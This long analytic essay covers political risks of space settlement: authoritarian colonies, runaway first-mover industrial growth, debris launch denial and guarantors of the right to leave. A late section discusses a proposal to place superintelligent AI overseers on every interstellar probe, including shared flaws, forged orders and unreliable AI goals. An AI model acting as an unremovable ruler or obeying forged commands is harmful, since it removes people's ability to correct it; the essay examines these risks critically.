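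The political scientist Julian Waller reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. His *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain* (2024), a study for the Marine Corps University's journal, considers settlements of tens to hundreds of people in the second half of this century or somewhat earlier. He gives three reasons to expect authoritarian rule. First, settlers will arrive as a crew with a chain of command. Second, the companies or space agencies that pay for the mission are themselves hierarchies, and even a democratic country does not run its military bases by election. Third, settlers will be unable to leave (Hirschman's "exit"), and objecting (his "voice") will be risky in a place where people depend on unity to stay alive.

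He describes three forms that such rule might take:

- A militarised settlement would give almost everyone a rank and a role under a single commander. It might have trouble replacing its leaders, especially if Earth kept sending officers who went home again while everyone else stayed.
- An oligarchy would put a small council in charge, like the merchants who ran Venice or the governors of a trading company. Waller thinks this the most plausible form.
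- Under vocational corporatism, each profession would govern itself, much as medieval guilds did, and send representatives to a common chamber.

Waller counts any government as authoritarian if it does not choose its leaders in competitive elections with a broad electorate. A guild chamber that argued openly and reversed its mistakes would count as authoritarian, although it would have much of the ability to correct itself. His study is therefore better evidence that early settlements will not be democracies than that they will all be closed. It also concerns very small communities, and he allows that migrants who leave Earth for religious or political reasons might establish something different.

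Settlers might also have more leverage than their inability to leave suggests. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, people with nowhere better to go stay silent, but the game leaves out strikes. If only three people can repair the water plant, they can exert pressure by refusing to work, even if they can't leave. Waller expects scarce, skilled workers to bargain hard, and the philosopher James Schwartz argues in Cockell's 2016 collection that workers on the Moon should have the right to strike. Robots that could repair the plant would remove this leverage.

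Cockell thinks tyranny can be avoided. In *Interplanetary Liberty* (2022), he accepts that central power is inevitable in space, and even beneficial, because anarchy would soon kill people. He wants to limit that power through the settlement's design. In the Space Settlement Progress interview *Freedom Engineering in Space*, he recommends several separate oxygen plants, greenhouses that add to the oxygen supply, more than one transport company and fewer cameras. He would also publish records of who makes the oxygen and who pays for it, and choose residents by lot to attend meetings about it. His *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* makes the same case for competing institutions.

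If a settlement has only one oxygen plant, a despot can control the supply by seizing one building. If it has five plants that can each supply 40 per cent of what it needs, he has to seize three before the rest can't supply enough. Engineers would want spare plants for safety anyway, so protecting freedom this way may add little cost. But Cockell concedes that a determined despot with enough support could still succeed, and that outsiders might then find it hard to free the settlement.

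Political ties between settlements might make it easier to rescue one that has become closed. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, looks to institutions to reduce the dangers of expansion into space, and he has elsewhere proposed a federation of planets. But as in federations on Earth, a central authority with the power to rescue closed members can also use that power to suppress open ones.

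### When a colony counts as independent

A space settlement adds to humanity's redundancy only if it could keep working if Earth's societies failed. Assessing settlements by the same four kinds of independence that apply to countries leads to different conclusions.

A space settlement cannot currently be legally independent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their citizens and companies do in space, so a settlement on Mars would remain under some state on Earth. Waller expects power to shift in practice to the people living there, because policing the settlement from Earth would be expensive and would antagonise them. He cites critics of McMurdo Station, the American base in Antarctica, who say it suffers from distant planning and too little local control.

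The military independence of a thin-walled space settlement is doubtful, since a single missile could destroy it. Distance would protect it from occupation better than from attack.

Economic independence is the hardest kind to achieve. A settlement that imports its computer chips and medicines would decline without shipments, so Earth could blockade it by not launching any. Biologists call a cell *totipotent* if it can grow into a whole organism. The philosopher Toby Ord applies the word to a system that needs nobody else and could eventually achieve anything that humanity on Earth could. A town of a few hundred people would not meet this standard for a long time. A cargo of sufficiently advanced robots might meet it sooner, but robots that only dig and build would not form a society that can argue about its mistakes.

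Settlers may also have less informational independence than their distance from Earth would lead one to expect. They would receive most news from Earth through a few antennas, and whoever controlled the antennas could censor all of it.

Cockell's *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010) argues that vast distances encourage isolation and self-sufficiency, which help tyranny to emerge. If a self-sufficient settlement became closed, it could ignore pressure from Earth because it would not need Earth's medicines or other supplies. The settlements best able to survive without Earth, and so most useful as a reserve for humanity, would therefore be the hardest to reopen.

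### How a small lead could become a large one

All this assumes that many groups get the chance to settle space. The first to build an industry there might take so much that nobody else could compete. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone develops machines that can make copies of themselves, or nearly everything they need, from the material of asteroids or planets.
2. The machines build solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. A very large number of such collectors is called a *Dyson swarm*, after the physicist Freeman Dyson.
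3. The collectors power more mining, which provides material for more collectors, so the swarm grows by a similar proportion in each period.
4. The swarm stays tiny for most of the project and then grows enormously in the last few years.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) used this loop to show how a civilisation could launch ships to every galaxy within reach. In its model, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into collectors. In a talk, *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong explained that the project starts with one square kilometre of collectors. The power supply stays flat for five years while the machines put material in place, then jumps when the first generation of collectors starts working and again with the second. Mining the planet takes 31 years, and 99 per cent of the material comes out in the last four.

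Anything that keeps doubling grows this way, since the last seven doublings always produce more than 99 per cent of the total. Armstrong called the timetable unrealistic and thought a real project would probably take a different form. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* describes the paper as "exploratory engineering", the study of machines that physics may allow but nobody can yet build. The model therefore shows what might follow from self-copying industry, but gives no evidence of when such industry will exist.

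Projections from this model suggest that a modest head start could leave the first mover with about five times its rival's energy after 36 years. They also suggest that a working swarm would grow about 80-fold in its first four years, so if the first mover had spent $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend about $40 billion to catch up.

A simple calculation shows what determines the size of the advantage. Suppose that two rivals start with equal investments and double at the same rate until they have used all the available sunlight. If the leader's head start is long enough for n doublings, its final share is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1):

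| Leader's head start | Doubling every five years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50.3% | 51% | 67% |
| One year | 53% | 67% | 99.98% |
| Five years | 67% | 97% | Practically 100% |

A year's lead gives almost no advantage if industry doubles every five years, but it is decisive if industry doubles every month. The ratio between the rivals' industries stays the same while both grow, but once all the available sunlight is in use, the follower can no longer grow.

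### Whether the first mover would win

This calculation bears on whether a country with 60 per cent of the world's output could take more than 60 per cent of the solar system, a question Tom Davidson leaves open in a Forethought essay. He points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took the rest would dwarf every economy on the planet. But other countries would see what was at stake and might refuse to let it happen.

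He argues that space would matter even if each country took only a share proportional to its economic output, because it could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country claimed 90 per cent of the solar system while it produced 90 per cent of the world's output, it would still control most of the sunlight after other countries had copied its machines.

The contest for the long-run future might have three stages, first for Earth, then for the solar system and finally for the galaxy. The last stage may matter least, because a ship bound for another star needs an enormous amount of energy, and whoever controlled the Sun's output could launch faster ships or interfere with everyone else's. A rough guess is that about 70 per cent of the long-run outcome depends on the contest for Earth and 30 per cent on the contest for the solar system, with almost nothing left for the third stage. If growth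 on Earth had already made one country dominant, however, the second stage would only confirm the result.

There are several reasons to doubt that the second stage would produce a single winner:

- The lead may never arise. Self-copying machines would be just as useful on Earth, so every government that had them would start expanding at once. None would willingly wait a year.
- A secret project is hard to imagine. Thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be almost invisible, and a company could claim that they only powered its asteroid mine. But most of the technology doesn't exist, and developing it might take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which rivals would notice.
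- Growth may slow down. In the same projections, the swarm is 80 times its first size after four years but only 150 times after five, so it no longer triples each year. Radiation damage and the difficulty of sending power across millions of kilometres could slow it further.
- A late rival could build closer to the Sun and shade the leader's collectors. The leader could respond by moving closer still, until the heat became too great. Having the best collectors might then matter more than having the first.

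The swarm would also be weak for most of its growth, and other countries could attack it while it was small. The first-mover argument is therefore strongest if growth is very fast, because rivals would have only weeks to notice, agree on a response and act.

### Whether debris could close the way

A first mover might also try to keep its rivals on the ground. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse asks whether someone could settle space and then fill the orbits around Earth with so much debris that nobody else could follow. He treats collisions as random, so if a rocket would hit E dangerous fragments on average on its way up, its chance of getting through is e^(−E).

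At present, only about one launch in two million would end in such a collision, because a rocket crosses the crowded orbits in minutes. Satellites that stay there for years face far more danger. They might one day set off *Kessler syndrome*, a chain reaction in which each collision makes fragments that cause further collisions. Moorhouse finds that, under very pessimistic assumptions, this would raise E to 0.25. At that level, 78 per cent of rockets would still get through, so space would remain accessible at a somewhat higher price.

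Deliberate debris could be much worse, because a launch's chance of getting through falls exponentially as E rises. At E = 10, a country would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that one got through. His formula implies that reaching E = 10 would take about 60,000 tonnes of millimetre-wide pellets. (He gives 6,000 tonnes, apparently because he made a mistake converting kilograms to tonnes.) That is about 30 times the payload that all countries launched in 2024, and would need some 400 flights of SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket now flying. At $1,000 a kilogram, launching the pellets would cost about $60 billion, and perhaps a fiftieth of that after 15 years if prices keep falling as fast as they have.

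Other countries would be unlikely to let hundreds of rockets carry pellets into orbit unopposed. They could bomb the launch sites or hurry their own ships into space before the debris blocked the way. They could also shield their ships. A fragment moving at several kilometres a second breaks up or vaporises when it hits even a thin sheet of foil, and a second layer can stop what is left. The International Space Station already uses shields of this kind. Launching debris from a base on the Moon would take less energy and be harder to stop, but the debris would have to slow down, and slowing it by skimming the atmosphere could take three to six months.

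Moorhouse concludes that blocking launches with debris would probably fail, though it could ruin the most useful orbits for satellites. In the comments on *Could space debris block access to outer space*, he says that debris matters much less than he had thought, but that there may be better ways to block launches. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* hints at one, which is to shoot rockets down just after launch. Armed forces already study how to do this to missiles, and the same weapons would work against rockets carrying settlers.

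### What the law allows

Current law would do little to restrain a first mover. The Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating any part of space through claims of sovereignty, use or occupation, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers mined material. An American law of 2015 lets citizens own what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States has persuaded many countries to sign, also treat extraction as compatible with the treaty.

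Practice so far supports the view that whoever collects material in space may keep it. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx together brought back less than 130 grams of asteroid material, and other governments raised little objection to Japan and the United States keeping it. But they had no reason to object to such small amounts, and they might react differently to a company that was taking apart Mercury.

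The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have treated the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but none of the countries that send people into space on their own rockets has ratified it. Solar collectors orbiting the Sun take energy without claiming territory, so their owner could argue that the ban on appropriation does not apply, even if the collectors left little light for anyone else. A government could also withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice.

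### Stars that nobody can conquer

If no single power wins and many groups reach other stars, plurality might become permanent, because each group could hold what it had. This would be an extreme form of *defence-dominance*, in which holding territory is much easier and takes far fewer resources than taking it. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented better ways to attack. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that the defenders' advantage could last indefinitely if it still held when technology had stopped improving.

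Defenders would probably have the advantage in a war between stars. An attacker has to send weapons across light years, while the defender can use the energy of its own star. An attacker 100 light years away sees the target as it was a century ago and has to guess what defences its weapons will meet. It would also have to wait a century after the weapons arrived to learn whether they had worked, and by then the survivors might have rebuilt. A cloud of dust around the defender's system could give warning of an attack and absorb part of it.

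The defender's advantage may be limited. If a defender needs a fifth of the energy that the attacker uses, a society with one star would be safe from any other society with one star, but not from an alliance of six such societies or from a first mover with more than five times its resources. New arrivals would also be vulnerable for decades, until they had built enough collectors to defend themselves. Defence-dominance therefore protects plurality only if nobody has gained too large a lead before it begins.

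It would also make the first division of the stars very important. If each group kept whatever it reached first, those most powerful in the early years of settlement would remain so. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill warns that the division could come soon after AI transforms industry, because sending small probes to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

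Permanent plurality would have a terrible downside, because the defences that made open societies impossible to conquer would also stop anyone from liberating closed ones. With strong enough defences, the Nazis could have ruled for as long as they could control their own people.

### People, ideas and armies

Strong defences that stop armies may not keep out ideas or people. Closed societies on Earth have reopened more often because of ideas or the movement of people than because of invasion, so the chance of a closed society in space reopening depends on whether ideas and people could still travel between stars.

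Ideas could travel most easily. An open society could broadcast its news, science and arguments by radio to everyone within range, without needing permission to enter their star systems. The news would be years old, but a picture of a freer and happier life would still be persuasive after four years. People would need receivers to hear it, though, and a government that controlled every machine could make sure they had none. Even if people heard the broadcast, they might not be interested if their government had designed them to approve of it. Messages could also spread bad ideas, so an open society might have reasons to stop listening.

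Crossing would be much harder for people, who would need a ship, a great deal of energy and a government willing to let them go. Cockell notes that only those with spacecraft can dissent by leaving. Arriving could also be dangerous. A ship of 1,000 tonnes moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 100,000 one-megaton bombs. A defender who waited to see whether it slowed down might wait too long, so defences built against weapons could also destroy refugees. Open societies could reduce this danger by agreeing on routes and signals in advance, but a closed government could copy the signals.

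Suppose, in the adapted Levins model, that societies at different stars have no influence on each other. Each year, an open society has a 1 per cent chance of closing, and a closed one has a 0.1 per cent chance of reopening. The open share settles at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9 per cent. With 1,000 such societies, about 90 would be open at any time, and the chance that all were closed at once would be negligible. Humanity as a whole would therefore be very unlikely to lose its capacity for correction, even though about nine tenths of its societies would lack that capacity at any given time.

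If AI removed even that small chance of reopening, every society would eventually close. With 1,000 stars, the last open society would close after about 750 years on average. With a million stars, it would close after about 1,440 years, because each doubling of the number of stars adds only 70 years. But if some societies could make their openness permanent, those societies would stay open however many others closed, though they could not help the closed ones.

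Isolation would also have to prevent each society from harming the others, as well as from being harmed by them. Physicists cannot rule out that some experiment or weapon could destroy many stars at once. If there were a billion societies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of using such a thing, at least one would almost certainly use it. The danger may be only theoretical, but it is one argument for supervising the probes that leave the solar system.

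### Trade in stars and trade in power

Goldstein and Salib doubt that the initial division of the stars would matter so much, because people trade. If one group reaches a star first but another could make better use of it, the second group can buy it, and both will be better off. Over time, resources would move to those who valued them most, regardless of who arrived first. MacAskill accepts that owners might sell or give away some stars, but still expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the initial one.

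Trade can put resources to better use without making ownership more equal. A first mover with 97 of 100 stars could sell 50 of them and would then have 47 stars plus the payment for the other 50. The buyers would gain too, but they would start with only three stars. Trade over such distances would also be difficult, because little except information would be worth sending, and a seller who was not paid would have no court to turn to and would wait years for a complaint to reach the buyer.

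The reply is weakest where the first holdings are political power. A buyer can take over a factory without affecting anyone's right to vote, but buying an inhabited star system may give the buyer authority over the people there. When Russia sold Alaska to the United States for $7.2 million in 1867, neither government asked the people who lived there. The sale moved the territory to a richer country with a more open government, but for decades afterwards most Alaska Natives were not citizens and could not vote.

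Open societies might still buy some people's freedom, as West Germany did for East German prisoners, but those payments did not persuade the East German regime to give up power. An ageless ruler whose machines already supplied everything he wanted would have even less reason to make a deal, and the people who would gain most from one would own nothing to offer him.

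## The problem of who guarantees the right to leave

If a ruler will not sell his people's freedom, they may be able to leave only if somebody stronger makes him let them go. Without a common power above the separate societies, any closed society can keep its people in, as East Germany did for twenty-eight years. But a power strong enough to make every society let its people leave would be close to a singleton. It could also stop people from leaving any of them, and nobody outside it could then help.

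Liberals have long disagreed about which of these dangers is worse. In *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas*, Levy describes one group of liberal thinkers who mainly fear the centralising state and value churches, families and local governments as protection against it. Another group considers those local authorities the greater threat. Anyone who wants a guarantor of exit has to agree with the second group at least that individuals sometimes need protection from the authority closest to them, because the guarantor protects them by overruling that authority.

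### Nozick's framework for utopia

The philosopher Robert Nozick used a thought experiment to examine the right to leave in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose you can create any world you like, including its inhabitants, but they can all do the same. They may stay in your world or leave for one of their own. Nozick called a world that everyone is free to leave an *association*, and a world that some people are not allowed to leave "an east-berlin".

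Some associations would be stable, because no member could imagine another stable association that she would prefer. Nobody in a stable association could exploit the others. If a monarch took half of what his nine subjects produced, the nine would be better off in an association of just themselves, so they would leave for it. Any other group whose members would do better on their own would leave too.

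The result holds only if leaving costs nothing. If moving would cost each subject a tenth of what she produces, the monarch can take slightly less than a tenth and keep them all. Nozick knew that in the real world, unlike in his model, people have to spend resources to find out about other communities and reach them, some communities attack their neighbours, and some keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

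His real-world version, which he called the framework, is a minimal state containing many self-governing communities. These need not be liberal, and the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives as examples a kibbutz without private property and a community that puts one form of worship at the centre of public life. The central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle disputes they could not settle peacefully themselves, and enforce each person's right to leave.

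Even this short list raises difficult cases, and Nozick named several. A community may have paid for someone's training because she promised to use it there. A man may be leaving children behind or fleeing punishment for a crime. It is also unclear what people may take with them when they leave. Hutterite colonies are religious communities that own everything in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give former members of one colony a share of its assets, so they were free to leave but could take almost nothing with them.

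Nozick suggested that people joining a community could protect themselves with a contract requiring it to compensate them if it later changed its rules. They could use the money to leave. This would help adults who join a community, but not people born into one. He also believed that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. A guarantor that enforced such contracts would be helping to stop people from leaving. If a whole generation signed away its right to leave, the framework would stop operating until the next generation came of age.

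Nozick wrote that he had nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances about how to control the central authority. But the record of federations gives only modest reason to rely on those devices, and his framework includes no remedy if they fail. He did propose that different regions of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from each other, though he expected them to share a common one.

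### Kukathas's weak state and Alexander's strong one

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would give the common power much less to do. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) argues that a free society is an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of superior and subordinate authorities. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts this with the view of many liberals, who would give minority groups special rights to protect their cultures but require them to respect their members' individual rights. Kukathas would give the groups no special rights but let them run themselves illiberally, and members who object could leave.

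Anyone who captured a state like this would gain little, which is its great advantage as a safeguard, but it would also do little for people whose group makes leaving hard. Kukathas (2001) recognises this tension in *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, saying that a belief in individual freedom can lead to two different societies, neither of which is necessarily acceptable to someone who values liberty.

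Kukathas distrusts strong states because of what actual states are like. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* quotes his objection to Nozick that the existing state "has a life, and interests, of its own", and replies that Nozick only had to show that an ideal state would be consistent with his framework. This is a fair defence of Nozick's theory, but people who set up a guarantor will get an actual institution, with staff and a budget to defend, so Kukathas's objection is more relevant here.

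The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined the opposite arrangement in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a large group of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group big enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, strict libertarians and people who want to lose weight all establish societies with their own charters. The wizard then creates a united government, UniGov, whose duties grow as he notices new problems:

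1. It maintains the only common army and crushes any community that invades another.
2. It stops communities from harming others indirectly, for example by emitting too much carbon.
3. It lets each community decide how much foreign media to admit, and prevents the others from broadcasting into it.
4. It runs embassies where anyone can ask for a free ticket out, and destroys any community that tries to stop people from reaching them.
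5. It regulates how parents raise children and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities.
6. It taxes people who were educated in a high-tax community and then moved away to avoid paying for it.

Most defences of exit ignore that a person who leaves needs somewhere to go. Alexander's design solves this problem with a guarantee that no real refugee has: UniGov's capital admits everyone, and people who like none of the existing communities can ask for a ship.

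Alexander writes that UniGov does very little. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes its job even more narrowly, as making all societies respect the right to leave. The list supports neither description. Most of the additions have a good reason, and several follow from guaranteeing exit. People can't leave for places they have never heard of, so UniGov needs teachers. Free movement lets people avoid taxes, so UniGov needs a tax office. A guarantor with a short list of duties would have the same reasons to extend it.

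The broadcasting rule also weakens the case for plurality. Closed societies have often reopened after their people or leaders learned how others lived, but UniGov would help these societies keep such news out. UniGov's lessons for children would be almost the only foreign influence left.

Alexander hopes that employers and rulers who might lose their people would treat them better. But he doubts that many people would use the right to leave. Canada is rich, nearby and mostly English-speaking, yet few of the Americans who threaten to move there ever do. Property, friends, family and jobs keep people where they are. Some rulers have also used emigration to get rid of their critics, which is another reason for caution.

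### People who cannot use the right

The philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a formal right to leave means little to someone raised without the means to use it. In many traditional groups, women and girls are the least able to leave, though they may have the most reason to. For example, a woman who left school at eleven, married at sixteen and has no money of her own may have nobody stopping her, but she has no job to go to, may lose her children, and has heard all her life that outsiders are wicked.

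Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, accepts that the value of a right of exit depends on the group, the society outside it and the person's status within the group. He disagrees with Okin about what follows. She holds that the right has to be realistic, which gives outsiders a reason to interfere with how groups treat girls. He thinks an authority with enough power over family life to do this may be more dangerous than the groups it supervises.

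Children are the hardest case, because they did not choose their community and cannot leave it on their own. Hall (2011) observes in *Origins and Departures* that liberal philosophy is about self-governing people, but everyone spends childhood governed by others. Nozick wrote that somebody must make sure children know the range of alternatives. He noted that a strict community might not want its young people to hear about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, but he left the problem open.

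American law faced a version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had considered the parents' religious freedom without asking what each child wanted. A child who later wanted to leave the community would have less schooling than most Americans.

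UniGov's compulsory lesson is one remedy, and *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* proposes another. It argues that compulsory schooling would let the state impose its own views on contested subjects. It also argues that communities need to trade, so they have to teach useful skills and will hear about the outside world. If parents still neglected a child's education, the child could sue them or the community's leaders for damages as an adult.

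The threat of a lawsuit might make some parents more careful, but the person best placed to sue has already escaped, found a lawyer and learned what she missed. Someone raised without knowing about the alternatives will not know she has a claim. The argument from trade is also weaker for a community whose machines supply everything it needs.

If one authority gives every child in the world a compulsory lesson about the alternatives to their own community, whoever captures that authority can mislead them all at once. Having several independent societies send teachers would be safer, but a community that resents one visiting teacher will resent several even more. And if parents can one day choose what their children want, the children may never wish to leave, however much they are told about other communities.

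### New communities and sealed ones

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to create new communities without any common guarantor. In 2023 he brought about 200 people to Montenegro for two months as an experiment called Zuzalu. His essay *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) describes what he learned from it and from later projects. He expects a world of "tribes", which experiment with culture, and "zones", which experiment with laws on land lent by an existing country.

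Leaving is easy in the temporary communities. Anyone who dislikes how one of them works can start a rival, and one of Zuzalu's offshoots has already split in two. But the participants all have passports and homes elsewhere. Established countries guarantee that they can leave, so these communities provide little evidence of what would happen without such countries.

Zones depend on their hosts even more directly. Buterin thinks that countries are very unlikely to give up sovereignty over even small pieces of land, and that a project without a host would need either its neighbours' consent or an army. Próspera, a zone of about 100 people in Honduras, pays the government 12 per cent of its tax revenue. Even so, in 2022 the Honduran congress repealed the law that had created such zones, and in 2024 the country's Supreme Court declared them unconstitutional.

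To prevent sudden reversals of this kind, Buterin suggests letting each new government raise or lower a zone's privileges by a moderate amount but not abolish them. Somebody would still have to enforce that rule on the government. Of the four kinds of independence, a zone has a little legal independence and no military independence, so it closes if its host does and adds almost nothing to humanity's redundancy.

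His proposals could do more to help people who need somewhere to go. A country could approve a tribe and automatically admit the 100 to 1,000 people on the tribe's list. It could also judge applicants by their work history or by who vouches for them, instead of by nationality. Such schemes would make entry easier without a world authority, though a persecuted peasant is less likely than a programmer to have someone to vouch for her.

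Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, returns to Nozick's framework and asks what could destroy it once AI is far more capable. He classifies worlds by two features. One is cultural integrity, meaning how well each society preserves its own way of life. The other is how easily people and ideas cross the borders between societies:

| | Open borders | Closed borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures keep their identity** | Many distinct societies learn from one another | Every society seals itself off and traps its members |
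| **Cultures lose their identity** | One culture takes over everywhere | Societies stagnate and nobody can found new ones |

Only the first of these is the world Nozick wanted. One culture might take over because a state wins the race for advanced AI, or because ideas evolve to spread like viruses without anyone planning it. Fear of this could lead societies to seal themselves off, with AI inspecting every message that crosses the border. The measures that keep a foreign culture out also trap members and silence dissent, while the measures that free members let the foreign culture in. Aaron Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem in a part of the article he contributed.

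The two dangers are less symmetrical if people and ideas are treated separately. A society could filter incoming ideas and still let anyone leave, as UniGov requires. But people who hear nothing from outside have little reason to leave, so some outside information has to get through. Aggarwal leaves open whether societies can make their defences selective enough.

Cultural integrity is also a doubtful thing to protect. A society that discovers a moral mistake and changes its values would score lower on it than one that never learns. Correction depends on whether people can change their culture, and a society can lose that ability while its culture stays intact.

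Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation that would guarantee free movement and help dissatisfied groups found new societies. It would also try to contain cultures that seek to expand everywhere, and exclude or even eliminate them if containment failed. These last powers are the most dangerous. Christianity, Islam, liberalism and communism have all sought converts throughout the world, so the federation would have to decide which movements count as expansionist. Whoever captured it could put any movement that threatened them in that category.

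### An overseer on every probe

The most detailed recent design for a guarantor is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to oversee whatever society its passengers or machines establish. The name comes from the *nightwatchman state*, a government that only protects people from force, theft and broken contracts.

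Galaxies are so far apart, the argument goes, that if an aggressor seized another galaxy, neighbouring societies might not find out for millions of years, and punishing the aggressor would take a lot of resources even then. Defence-dominance would protect societies from conquest, but three dangers would remain. Societies might waste enormous resources racing to claim territory. One of them might carry out an experiment that destroyed everyone, for example by triggering a vacuum collapse that spread at the speed of light. Or a cruel society might create suffering on an astronomical scale, protected by its own defences. Since nobody could punish such acts in time, something already present where they would happen has to prevent them.

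Each overseer would therefore be stronger than the society it watched. It would monitor large factories and new AI systems, block forbidden activities, and stop any ship from leaving without a copy of the overseer on board. It might also enforce contracts between distant societies and collect taxes for shared projects. The inhabitants would govern themselves in everything else.

The code does not give individuals a right to leave their society. An overseer would check every departing ship, but it would have no duty to make a ruler let anyone board. The ban on astronomical suffering might stop the cruellest regimes, yet a dictator who kept his subjects comfortable and ignorant would break no rule. Adding a right of exit would take only a small change to the text, but the overseer's work would grow greatly because it would have to watch households and police stations as well as factories. Two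 societies could instead use the contract service to guarantee each other's citizens free passage, but a closed society would have no reason to sign.

The essay acknowledges that the code could make a mistake permanent. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, while dangerous groups will evade or rewrite one that is too narrow or too easy to change. The overseers would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, perhaps after a vote of everyone. But votes from the far side of the Milky Way could take up to 100,000 years to arrive, and anyone able to forge the result could give orders to every overseer that received it.

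A fault in the overseers would be just as serious, since all the copies would share it. The essay suggests building overseers to different designs but notes that this raises the chance that at least one is flawed. If each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, using a single design leaves a 1 per cent chance that every society lives under a flawed overseer. Using five designs cuts that chance to one in ten billion, but raises the chance that at least some societies live under a flawed overseer to 4.9 per cent.

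Five designs are clearly better if a flawed overseer harms only the people under it, but worse if a single unsupervised society could destroy everyone. The right number of designs therefore depends on whether physics allows a weapon that powerful, which nobody yet knows. So the essay proposes delaying departures until people have reflected on the rules and understand the dangers better.

Its authors say they would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the overseers would enforce only the narrow code. They think it will eventually be possible to build AI with a provably limited remit. If they are right, Kukathas's objection would not apply to the overseer, because it would have no interests of its own. If they are wrong, every inhabited star would have a ruler that nobody could remove, chosen before the first settlers left. Nobody can currently give an AI system reliable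 goals, which is as much a reason to wait before sending the probes as to equip them.

### Several guarantors in place of one

Several powers could jointly guarantee exit and peace. In 1839 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence and neutrality. This kept Belgium out of war for 75 years, until Germany, which had inherited Prussia's promise, invaded in 1914. Britain then went to war, and Belgium recovered its independence four years later. A guarantee can therefore survive betrayal by one guarantor, though in this case it took a terrible war.

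Whether a guarantee obliges anyone to act can depend on its wording. In 1867 the European powers gave Luxembourg a "collective" guarantee, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, later said that it did not oblige any of them to act alone. When Germany occupied Luxembourg in 1914, Britain did not treat the occupation as a cause for war.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that when a government bars its exits, each of five powers has a 60 per cent chance of being willing to intervene. Each also has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to misuse the right to intervene for its own purposes. If they decide independently:

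| Who may act | Chance of a response when exits close | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A single guarantor | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 99% | 41% |
| Three of five together | 68% | 0.9% |
| All five together | 8% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of the five to agree is better than a single guarantor on both counts. But if the offender is one of the five, three of the other four must agree, and the chance of a response falls to 48 per cent. The figures also hold only if the powers are independent. If they share an ideology or rely on the same AI, they may misuse the right together.

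Mutual guarantees mainly help ensure that closed societies cannot conquer all the rest. They protect the right to leave less reliably, because governments are more willing to fight for a neighbour's border than for its citizens' right to cross it. Governments can also agree to stop people from leaving. In a 1969 agreement with East Germany, Hungary promised not to let East Germans travel on to the West without permission. Hungary joined the international refugee convention in 1989 and suspended that promise in September of that year.

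### Separate territories and narrow remits

Giving each guarantor a separate territory would protect a different premise, that closures have separate causes. If ten regions each had their own guarantor and one were captured, the other nine would remain. Nozick's suggestion that regions try different frameworks is a mild version of this, and it would also let regions learn from one another's rules.

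But each overseer would be supreme within its region. People in a captured region would be as badly off as under a world government, unless a neighbouring overseer could force the border open. Overseers with that power would be rival great powers, with the usual reasons to arm and fight. If they lacked it, the captured region might never reopen, and openness could no longer spread faster than closure. Separate territories therefore protect humanity's capacity for correction better than one guarantor would, but they do little for the people in the region that fails.

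A guarantor that enforced only the right to leave and a ban on aggression would help open societies survive beside closed ones and keep influencing them, because people could still move between the two. It would also stop conquest, but an ideology could still spread to every society without an army, and a society could still build a weapon that could kill everyone. The main weakness, as with any world authority with narrow powers, is that a force strong enough to defeat any society's border guards could also be used to arrest journalists.

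One answer is to limit the guarantor's means as well. From 1922 the League of Nations' high commissioner for refugees, Fridtjof Nansen, issued travel documents to people without a country. He had no soldiers, but more than 50 governments recognised these "Nansen passports", and about 450,000 people received them. Embassies can help in a similar way. By the end of September 1989, about 4,000 East Germans had taken refuge in the grounds of West Germany's embassy in Prague, and East Germany agreed to let them go west.

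A guarantor that has only documents, embassies and ships would be hard to turn into a tyranny. It would help most by finding people a place to go, which is often the larger obstacle. But it could not open a border that a government was determined to keep shut. Nansen's passports helped Russians who had already fled and did nothing for those still inside the Soviet Union. East Germany did give way in Prague, but its allies were deserting it and it wanted no scandal before its fortieth anniversary.

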